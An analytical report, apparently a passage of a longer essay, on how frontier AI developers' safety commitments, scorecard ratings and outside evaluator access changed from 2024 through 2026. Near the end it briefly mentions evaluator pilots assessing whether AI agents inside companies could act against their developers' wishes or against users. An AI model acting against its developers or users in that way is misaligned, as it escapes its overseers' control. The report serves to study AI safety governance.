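| OpenAI | Dissolved two safety teams; widened the purpose of its computing pledge | Board committee that can delay releases; access for the US institute | Two governments tested o1 before release |
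| Anthropic | Less frequent tests, no fixed safety margin, and an exception for competitors' conduct | Outside review; threshold for automated AI research; limits on non-disparagement clauses | Two governments tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release |
| Google DeepMind | None documented | First safety framework | UK access before release; second version of the framework |
| Meta | None documented in testing | Seoul commitments | Published a framework, but no known government test before release |
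| xAI | No earlier commitments to compare | Seoul commitments | Published only a draft framework |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a documented record of loosening safety commitments in 2024. OpenAI disbanded teams doing safety work, while Anthropic mainly relaxed rules that its models had not yet triggered. Both companies also expanded governments' access to their models during the year.

The lack of any known loosening at Google DeepMind and Meta is weak evidence of good practice. Anthropic published both versions of its policy, so anyone could compare them, and OpenAI's former staff described its testing to reporters. Google DeepMind and Meta had no earlier frameworks to weaken, and few of their employees spoke publicly about how they tested models. If either company had shortened its tests in 2024, outsiders would probably not have found out.

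## What systematic scorecards found

Resignations and leaks reveal most about companies whose staff talk to outsiders. Scorecards reduce this bias by using the same questions for every company. Several research groups have published scorecards that bear on 2024, but none has scores for developers from both the start and the end of the year, so none directly measures whether safety practice loosened. The scorecards also rely heavily on what companies publish, and a company can publish more about its safety work while doing less of it.

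### Why OpenAI came first on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 signatories. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The vague wording of the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

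OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest with 13%. The average was 53%.

OpenAI led even though it dissolved two safety teams that year and had to release former staff from secret promises not to criticise it. The main reason is that Wang and colleagues counted only information that companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly because they considered it fairer for companies to control their own scores. Reports that OpenAI had given the Superalignment team too little computing power therefore could not lower its score.

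The study also scored each company on its flagship model at the end of the year. For OpenAI, much of the evidence about testing came from the system card for o1, which two governments had tested before release. The hurried tests of GPT-4o in May did not affect the score.

Companies also kept their points if they did something that conflicted with a commitment. For example, Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework, and it could not lose that point by dissolving a research team.

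Some of OpenAI's points reflected improvements made in 2024. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their August agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. They were also the only companies whose published red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments.

OpenAI scored zero for empowering trust and safety teams. To earn this point, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee but found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. Their explanation doesn't mention the Superalignment team, so the score is not a verdict on it. Thirteen other companies, including Anthropic, also scored zero, and only Google and Inflection earned the point.

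The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The study's abstract gives their average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which received full marks by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Counting it as zero gives 17%. By either figure, companies had published little about how they protect their models from theft. Some secrecy about security is sensible, so a low score does not show that a company's models were easy to steal.

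Default points had a larger effect on scores for the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images. The average was 92%, but many companies earned full marks because they made no models of that kind. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

The study shows that OpenAI had published more evidence of compliance than its competitors by the end of 2024. Because there is no earlier edition for comparison, the study cannot show whether OpenAI's practice got better or worse during the year.

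### The rise and fall of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build their flagship models, what they disclose about risks, and how people use the models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their method for both the 2024 and 2025 editions, so these averages may not mean that companies became more open and then more secretive.

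The first Foundation Model Transparency Index relied on public information that its researchers gathered about ten companies. The 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators, but its researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, each company's report included previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. Much of the rise in scores therefore came from asking companies directly. The public learned more, but the rise doesn't show that companies had begun to test their models more carefully.

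Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index, 55 were new, 36 were altered and nine were unchanged. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for broadly describing what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies scored also changed. The researchers contacted 23 companies, but only seven submitted reports, half as many as in 2024. The researchers wrote reports on six more, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which the index had not scored before. Reports written by the researchers scored about half as much on average as those written by companies, partly because outsiders cannot disclose a company's private information. The average score could therefore have fallen even if no company had become more secretive.

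Comparing the same companies over time removes one of these problems. The table covers eight of the nine companies that appeared in both 2024 and 2025. Some of the 2024 scores are calculated from the changes Wan and colleagues report.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
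| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |

The first six companies' scores fell by an average of 15.5 points. Including the two companies that improved reduces the average fall to just under six points. The ninth company, AI21 Labs, also fell slightly.

Mistral's fall is the largest and probably the hardest to interpret. The company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from a model with publicly downloadable weights to one with private weights. Anthropic also stopped writing its own report, so its small decline may reflect the method more than a change in its openness.

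The best evidence of a real decline is specific information that companies stopped disclosing. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider and described how it caught and punished misuse of its models. A year later it did not name a provider, and the system card for its o3 model included much less about enforcement. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. The name of a cloud provider, however, has little to do with safety.

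OpenAI's 14-point fall is therefore a poor measure of its safety reporting. Its 2025 total was low in large part because it was secretive about training data and computing power. It earned 60% of the available points on risks, against an average of 32%, and 80% on safeguards, against an average of 37%. It was also one of four companies that evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results with the model.

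The dates make it even harder to say when any decline happened. The second edition appeared in May 2024, the month OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, and the third scored the companies' flagship models as of May 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order about eight months into that period. The index has no scores from January 2025, so it can't separate changes made before the revocation from those made after it.

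The earlier scores may be more informative about OpenAI. It gained only one point between October 2023 and May 2024, less than any other company in the table with scores for both years, even though the new method let it add information that had not been public. This suggests that OpenAI had not become much more open by the May resignations, although the industry's average had risen sharply.

### SaferAI's ratings of written plans

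SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' stated plans for identifying and managing severe risks. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) covered its first ratings on 2 October 2024. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral were rated "very weak", and xAI scored zero.

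SaferAI published new ratings in July 2025, this time as percentages. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The ratings for Anthropic and Google DeepMind had fallen since October.

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy 13 days after Chow's article, so the first rating judged the old policy. Anthropic's score then fell, as one would expect after it relaxed its rules on testing and on competitors' conduct. If those changes caused the fall, the index reflected a loosening that happened before the 2024 election.

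That conclusion is tentative. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the two rounds as the same analysis, but the scale had changed. A score of 2.2 out of 5 converts to 44%, which would make Anthropic's fall nine percentage points, but the two scales may not be directly comparable. The July rating could also reflect changes made in 2025.

These ratings reward companies for publishing safety plans, as Meta's rise shows. Meta scored half as much as Google DeepMind in October 2024, then published its first safety framework and had overtaken Google DeepMind by the following July. Publishing a plan is an improvement because outsiders can then hold the company to it, but Meta may have tested its models no more carefully than before. Google DeepMind objected that SaferAI had not taken all of the company's safety work into account.

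*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller study from SaferAI. It scores the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 51%.

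The scores are low partly because the study compared a young industry with much older ones. But it also found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard to tell later whether a company kept its word. Some revisions weakened commitments without a clear explanation. Stelling and colleagues warn that the frameworks may not match what companies do.

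### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks independent experts to grade AI developers. It published its first *AI Safety Index* in December 2024. According to IEEE Spectrum's summary, quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic received a C, the highest grade among the six companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Zhipu AI received D+ or lower, and Meta failed.

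OpenAI scored 83% on one assessment of its record to the end of 2024 and no better than D+ on another. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues checked whether OpenAI had published evidence of meeting some loosely worded promises, while the institute's experts judged whether the company's risk assessment and safety procedures were good enough.

The next table compares the first edition with two later ones, using grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026). The numbers in brackets use a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

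| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

The table appears to show OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta improving in the year after US policy changed, but the comparison is weak because the experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the panel has changed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took part in the first edition but was not one of the seven reviewers in 2026.

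The two latest editions are easier to compare because 35 of the 37 indicators used in July 2026 came from the previous edition, and the panel was almost the same. The three leading companies' scores changed by less than 0.1. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03.

Small changes in a grade can hide the loss of an important promise, because each grade combines many features of a document. The 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse this change, yet the company's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between the two editions. The institute also praised the framework for its detail and its commitment to outside audits, which may explain the higher grade.

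Axios published *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* in July 2026, but part of that retreat was older. The institute noted that some companies now made their pledges depend on what competitors did, and Anthropic had introduced such an exception in October 2024.

### Why scorecards and insiders can both be right

The scorecards suggest that companies disclosed more about their models in early 2024 and that some had written better plans for managing severe risks by early 2025. SaferAI's lower rating for Anthropic is a sign of movement the other way. The scorecards provide little evidence about how thoroughly companies tested their models, or how many people and how much computing power they gave to safety. Those were the main subjects of the complaints from OpenAI's staff.

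A company could gain a point on the rubric that Wang and colleagues used by publishing its safety test results for the first time, even if it had cut the tests from eight weeks to one. Its testers could still truthfully say that safety practice had become worse.

OpenAI, for example, earned two of the three points for protecting model weights because it had described secure research environments and access controls. The third point was for a programme to detect insider threats, and the researchers found no evidence that OpenAI had one. William Saunders's testimony about weak security could still be true, because OpenAI might have improved after he left, or the published measures might have had gaps.

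Scorecards can also prompt the disclosures they measure. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point for protecting model weights. The 2025 transparency index found that eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that companies made for the index. Companies could make these disclosures without improving their security.

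Large companies may have an advantage on these scorecards. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74% on the White House commitments, against 41% for the other signatories. Members may have taken the promises more seriously, but they also have more staff to write policies and reports. Scores can also understate a company's safety work, since a company that does careful work but keeps it private will score badly.

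A scorecard ranks OpenAI against other companies, while a former employee is more likely to compare it with what it used to be or what it had promised. OpenAI could have been ahead of most competitors in December 2024 and still have been less careful than a year earlier.

The Future of Life Institute tries to close part of the gap by surveying companies and using investigative journalism as well as the companies' own publications. Five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026. But the institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies say, and that it is difficult to tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

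The 2025 transparency index included a question about how companies divide their computing power among the teams that build and release their models. OpenAI earned no points on this or any of the index's other questions about computing power. People could have checked the Superalignment researchers' complaint if OpenAI had made a similar disclosure in 2024 that covered safety research.

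## What the 2024 record implies about the effect of 2025 policy

No scorecard measured safety practice at both the start and end of 2024, which makes it harder to tell how the later change in US policy affected it. Nobody can observe what developers would have done without that change, so anyone who blames the policy for later loosening is also guessing, often without saying so, how practice was already changing.

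### How an earlier decline changes the estimate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone could score frontier developers' safety practice out of 100, and that the scores were 80 in 2023, 70 in 2024 and 55 in 2025. The score fell by 10 points before the policy changed. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have reached 60 in 2025 under the old policy, so the new policy would account for only 5 points of that year's 15-point fall. Attributing all 15 points to the new policy assumes that the score would otherwise have stayed at 70.

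This second estimate depends heavily on the 2024 score. The trend projection is twice the 2024 score minus the 2023 score, so each point of error in the 2024 score moves the estimate by two points. The table varies the 2024 score and holds the other two scores fixed.

| 2024 score | Before-and-after estimate | 2025 score if the trend had continued | Estimate allowing for the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
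| 75 | 20 | 70 | 15 |
| 70 | 15 | 60 | 5 |
| 65 | 10 | 50 | −5 |

In the last row, the new policy appears to have slowed the decline. The 2024 score could easily be off by five points. Someone who gave the most weight to OpenAI's dissolved teams would score the year lower than someone who gave the most weight to government tests before release.

The 2023 score is uncertain too, because some old practices, such as OpenAI's exit agreements, came to light late. If the true 2023 score was 72, practice had hardly declined by 2024. Continuing that trend would give a score of 68 in 2025, and policy's share of the decline would rise to 13 points. So evidence that OpenAI was careless before 2024 doesn't necessarily weaken the case against 2025 policy, because it lowers the baseline but can also make the decline during 2024 look smaller.

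Two scores are also weak evidence of a trend. All three scores are consistent with a decline that was speeding up anyway, from 10 points to 15, in which case policy had no effect. They are also consistent with 2024 being one bad year, after which practice would have recovered to 75 without the policy change, in which case policy lowered the score by 20 points.

A better method would compare developers that US policy affected with others that it didn't. If scores for safety practice fell by 15 points at American companies and by 9 elsewhere, and the two groups had moved together before the policy changed, policy would account for about 6 points of the American decline. Nobody has scores good enough to do this. Even with good scores, the method might underestimate the effect of policy, because a French or Chinese developer that loosens its rules to keep up with American companies is responding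 to US policy indirectly.

Without such data, the case has to rest on the timing of decisions and the reasons people gave for them.

### Could companies have acted in anticipation?

Almost all of the documented loosening in 2024 came before the presidential election on 5 November.

| Event | Date (2024) | Days from the election |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o after a hurried week of tests | 13 May | 176 before |
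| News breaks that OpenAI has dissolved the Superalignment team | 17 May | 172 before |
| Altman widens the purpose of the computing pledge | 1 August | 96 before |
| Fortune reports that Altman has told staff nonprofit control will end | 13 September | 53 before |
| Anthropic relaxes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 15 October | 21 before |
| News emerges that OpenAI is disbanding AGI Readiness | 23 October | 13 before |
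| OpenAI publishes its restructuring plan | 27 December | 52 after |

The change in US policy could still explain loosening in 2024 if companies anticipated it. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's executive order on AI, and a company that expected him to win might have relaxed its commitments early.

Biden's executive order on AI didn't prohibit most of the steps companies took to loosen their safety commitments in 2024, so OpenAI could dissolve a safety team in May without counting on the order's repeal. OpenAI might have cared more about stricter rules that a second Biden term could bring, but the election was still undecided then.

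Companies also had little to lose by delaying most of these decisions. A company can shorten its tests or move staff within weeks, so one that expected Trump to win could have waited until November to learn the result. If companies were acting in anticipation of his policies, their changes should have clustered after the election, but OpenAI's main cluster came in May.

The companies also did not act in other ways as though they expected federal scrutiny to end. On 29 August, seven weeks after the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their new models. In the October policy that relaxed its testing rules, Anthropic wrote that it would delete a model's weights if it could not protect them adequately by any other means. It also expected its next security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to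 work on security or related tasks. A company preparing for deregulation would have had little reason to publish these statements three weeks before the vote.

OpenAI's restructuring is the most plausible case of a developer anticipating the 2025 policy change, because it took more than a year and so had to start early. But the main legal obstacle was state charity law, which a new president could not repeal.

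Companies may instead have expected that neither party would pass strict AI rules soon. That expectation would have been reasonable in 2024 and could have encouraged them to loosen their safety commitments, but it isn't an effect of the policy Trump adopted in 2025.

### The reasons developers gave for later changes

The most direct evidence of policy's role comes from companies that explained why they changed their rules after 2024, and Anthropic's explanation is the fullest. On 24 February 2026, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt the strictest only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It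 kept its existing protections.

Anthropic blamed a combination of three problems. One was that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Another was that a single company would struggle to meet the policy's highest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the report's own top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

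The remaining problem was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. Anthropic was saying that the political climate contributed to its decision to weaken a safety commitment, which is evidence against the view that the 2025 change had no effect. But it also complained that governments had moved slowly over the past three years, including almost two years under Biden.

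Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave politics a smaller role. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the revision was primarily meant to fix design flaws. He said it did not come from a sudden realisation that sufficient regulation was unlikely, a realisation he called "not a very recent update".

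Of the old policy's flaws, the incentive to underestimate danger seems to have troubled Karnofsky most. If Anthropic had decided that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. This problem would have arisen under any president once models came close to the thresholds.

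Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, within weeks of Trump revoking Biden's order. His new job could also explain the timing. He had just started full-time, with the policy as his main focus, after advising on it since roughly the autumn of 2024. He also wrote that things might be different if there were "strong and broad political will" to slow AI down. On this account, federal policy could have saved the pause commitment, but only if it had been much stricter than Biden's.

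Both explanations deserve some caution, because a company that breaks a promise has an interest in blaming circumstances, and an executive who designed the replacement has an interest in calling the original badly designed. Anthropic's criticism of the political climate is a little more credible because the company was negotiating with the Pentagon at the time and had a reason to avoid antagonising the government.

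Competition appears in these explanations at least as often as politics. An Anthropic executive told *Time* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

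In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It cited OpenAI's own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field, and gave no political reason.

The number of safety policy revisions would be a misleading measure of the effect of 2025 US policy. The changelog of Anthropic's July 2026 policy lists one revision in the 16 months before Trump took office and seven in the 18 months after, but the count doesn't show whether a revision was major or minor, or whether it made the policy stricter. Anthropic also had more reason to revisit the thresholds as its models got closer to them.

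### Four explanations for the later loosening

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* treats Anthropic's 2026 revision as part of a trend of frontier companies progressively weakening their commitments "as profit incentives grow". The history of the exception for competitors' conduct supports this well. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, OpenAI added its own in April 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic made its strictest safeguards depend largely on what others did.

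According to Karnofsky, METR's 2023 post introducing such policies already suggested that a developer that had exhausted the alternatives could keep going if others' progress was unacceptably risky. So the later exceptions extended a principle that predated the 2025 change in US policy.

The trend is less clear outside OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind adopted its first safety framework in 2024. Wan and colleagues report that the average transparency score rose that year and fell in 2025, though changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall.

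Those who think policy sped up the loosening can argue that voluntary promises were worth more to companies while regulation seemed likely. A good record might have helped a company shape the coming rules or persuade officials that it needed fewer rules. Once the government made clear that it wanted speed, a promise could lose that value even though nobody had rescinded it. Anthropic comes closest to this position. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, governments would help put in place safeguards that no company could manage alone.

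Federal pressure also went beyond repealing an order. The Center for AI Safety noted reports that the White House had pressed Republican lawmakers in Utah to drop an AI safety bill. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government was willing to punish a developer for a restriction it disliked, but the dispute concerned military use, not safety testing, and Anthropic kept its restrictions.

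This explanation is most convincing for promises that relied on government help, such as Anthropic's higher thresholds. It is less convincing for testing time or safety staff, which companies could control on their own.

The 2024 record may also reflect turmoil at one company, OpenAI. Most of Kahn's sources thought the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power got worse after Altman's dismissal and return, and many of the resignations followed within a year. The board later gave its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay releases, which looks like a partial recovery.

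If this is right, there was no industry-wide decline in 2024 that could have continued into 2025, and policy could be responsible for more of what came later. In the invented example, policy would account for at least 15 points instead of 5. Playing down the events of 2024 as OpenAI's internal problems therefore strengthens the case against 2025 policy.

Turmoil at OpenAI explains why so much happened there in May 2024, but not why Anthropic, which had no boardroom crisis, relaxed its rules that October. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI was still dissolving safety teams in 2026, long after the people on the losing side of its crisis had left.

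The last explanation is that competition and the need for capital drove both company practice and federal policy. The Center for AI Safety describes a cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development encourages more loosening. Trump's replacement order aimed at American "dominance" in AI, so officials were also worried about losing a race. If the same fear drove companies and officials, practice and policy would have changed together even if neither had influenced the other.

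Comparing developers' practice before and after 20 January 2025 cannot separate the effect of the new policy from that of a new competitor. On that day, Trump revoked Biden's order and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 reasoning model. The need for money also grew. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and announced $110 billion of new investment in early 2026, about 17 times as much.

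Competition doesn't always lower standards. In September 2026, Anthropic publicly promised to give outside evaluators much deeper access, and Altman promised the same in response. Companies can compete for trust as well as speed, particularly after something has gone wrong.

These explanations overlap, but competition best explains why there was a trend at all. It fits the dates, and developers cite it. Turmoil fits what happened at OpenAI in early 2024. Policy probably contributed after January 2025, mainly by making governments less likely to bind all developers to the same rules, but the available evidence isn't enough to credibly estimate how much.

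### Safeguards that grew after policy changed

Several safeguards grew stronger after federal policy changed, whereas most should have weakened if that policy had been the main thing keeping developers careful. In May 2025, four months after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards that its own safety policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that without a company policy like this, Anthropic would not have made those models so resistant to misuse.

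Outside evaluators also gained access they lacked in 2024, when METR and Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o only after its launch. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a pilot for assessing the risk that AI agents inside these companies act against their developers' wishes. Federal policy still favoured growth at the time, so this is fairly good evidence that safeguards could improve without encouragement from Washington.

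The agreements that followed in the autumn are harder to interpret, because federal policy had changed again. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's response to an alarming series of AI safety failures. The one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and companies were to police their own compliance.

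Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions both the accord and the company's September promise. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors.

The accord can't have been the original cause of these agreements. Altman made his promise on 12 September, 17 days before the signing, and he was responding to Anthropic's. The accord may still have made the promises harder to abandon. The safety failures that worried the White House probably influenced the companies directly too.

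The new access has limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access only to agreed areas. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks and focuses on OpenAI's own alignment tests. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users.

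Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". But he pointed out that they fell short of Altman's promise to give evaluators access like an employee's, and that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the accord without mentioning that promise. OpenAI did deliver something real, but it measured the agreements against the easier of two promises, much as Altman had restated the computing pledge in 2024 to make it easier to keep.

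Anthropic gave METR broader access but controlled much of what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

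After January 2025, California, New York and the European Union began to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI has issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that California and Delaware won from OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring. Comparing developers' practice before and after the 2025 change in federal policy therefore measures the combined effect of the federal retreat and the pressure from states and the European Union.

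### What an earlier decline cannot show

A decline that began before a policy doesn't prove that the policy had no effect. Suppose that in the invented example Biden's approach slowed the decline, holding the 2024 fall to 10 points instead of 15. Someone watching in 2024 would have seen only that practice was getting worse under Biden's approach. If Trump then ended that approach, practice would fall by 15 points in 2025, with 10 points due to the existing trend and 5 to his policy change.

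But Biden's order and the voluntary commitments may have restrained companies less than that. OpenAI neglected its computing pledge and then reworded it while the order was in force. The less these policies restrained companies in 2024, the less restraint Trump could remove. This evidence reduces his share of the blame, but it also counts against Biden's reliance on voluntary promises.

Voluntary commitments restrained companies in some cases. Anthropic introduced safeguards in May 2025 that took a lot of work from many parts of the company, although no federal rule required them. Anthropic described their cost as reasonable. Keeping its promise to pause would have cost far more, and Anthropic dropped that promise before its models clearly reached the point where it would apply.

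Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would have paused for long on its own because of such a policy, and Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would. If they are right, the 2026 revision changed Anthropic's promises more than its likely behavior. Only a rule that also bound its competitors would have made a long pause likely, and neither Biden's order nor Trump's contained such a rule.
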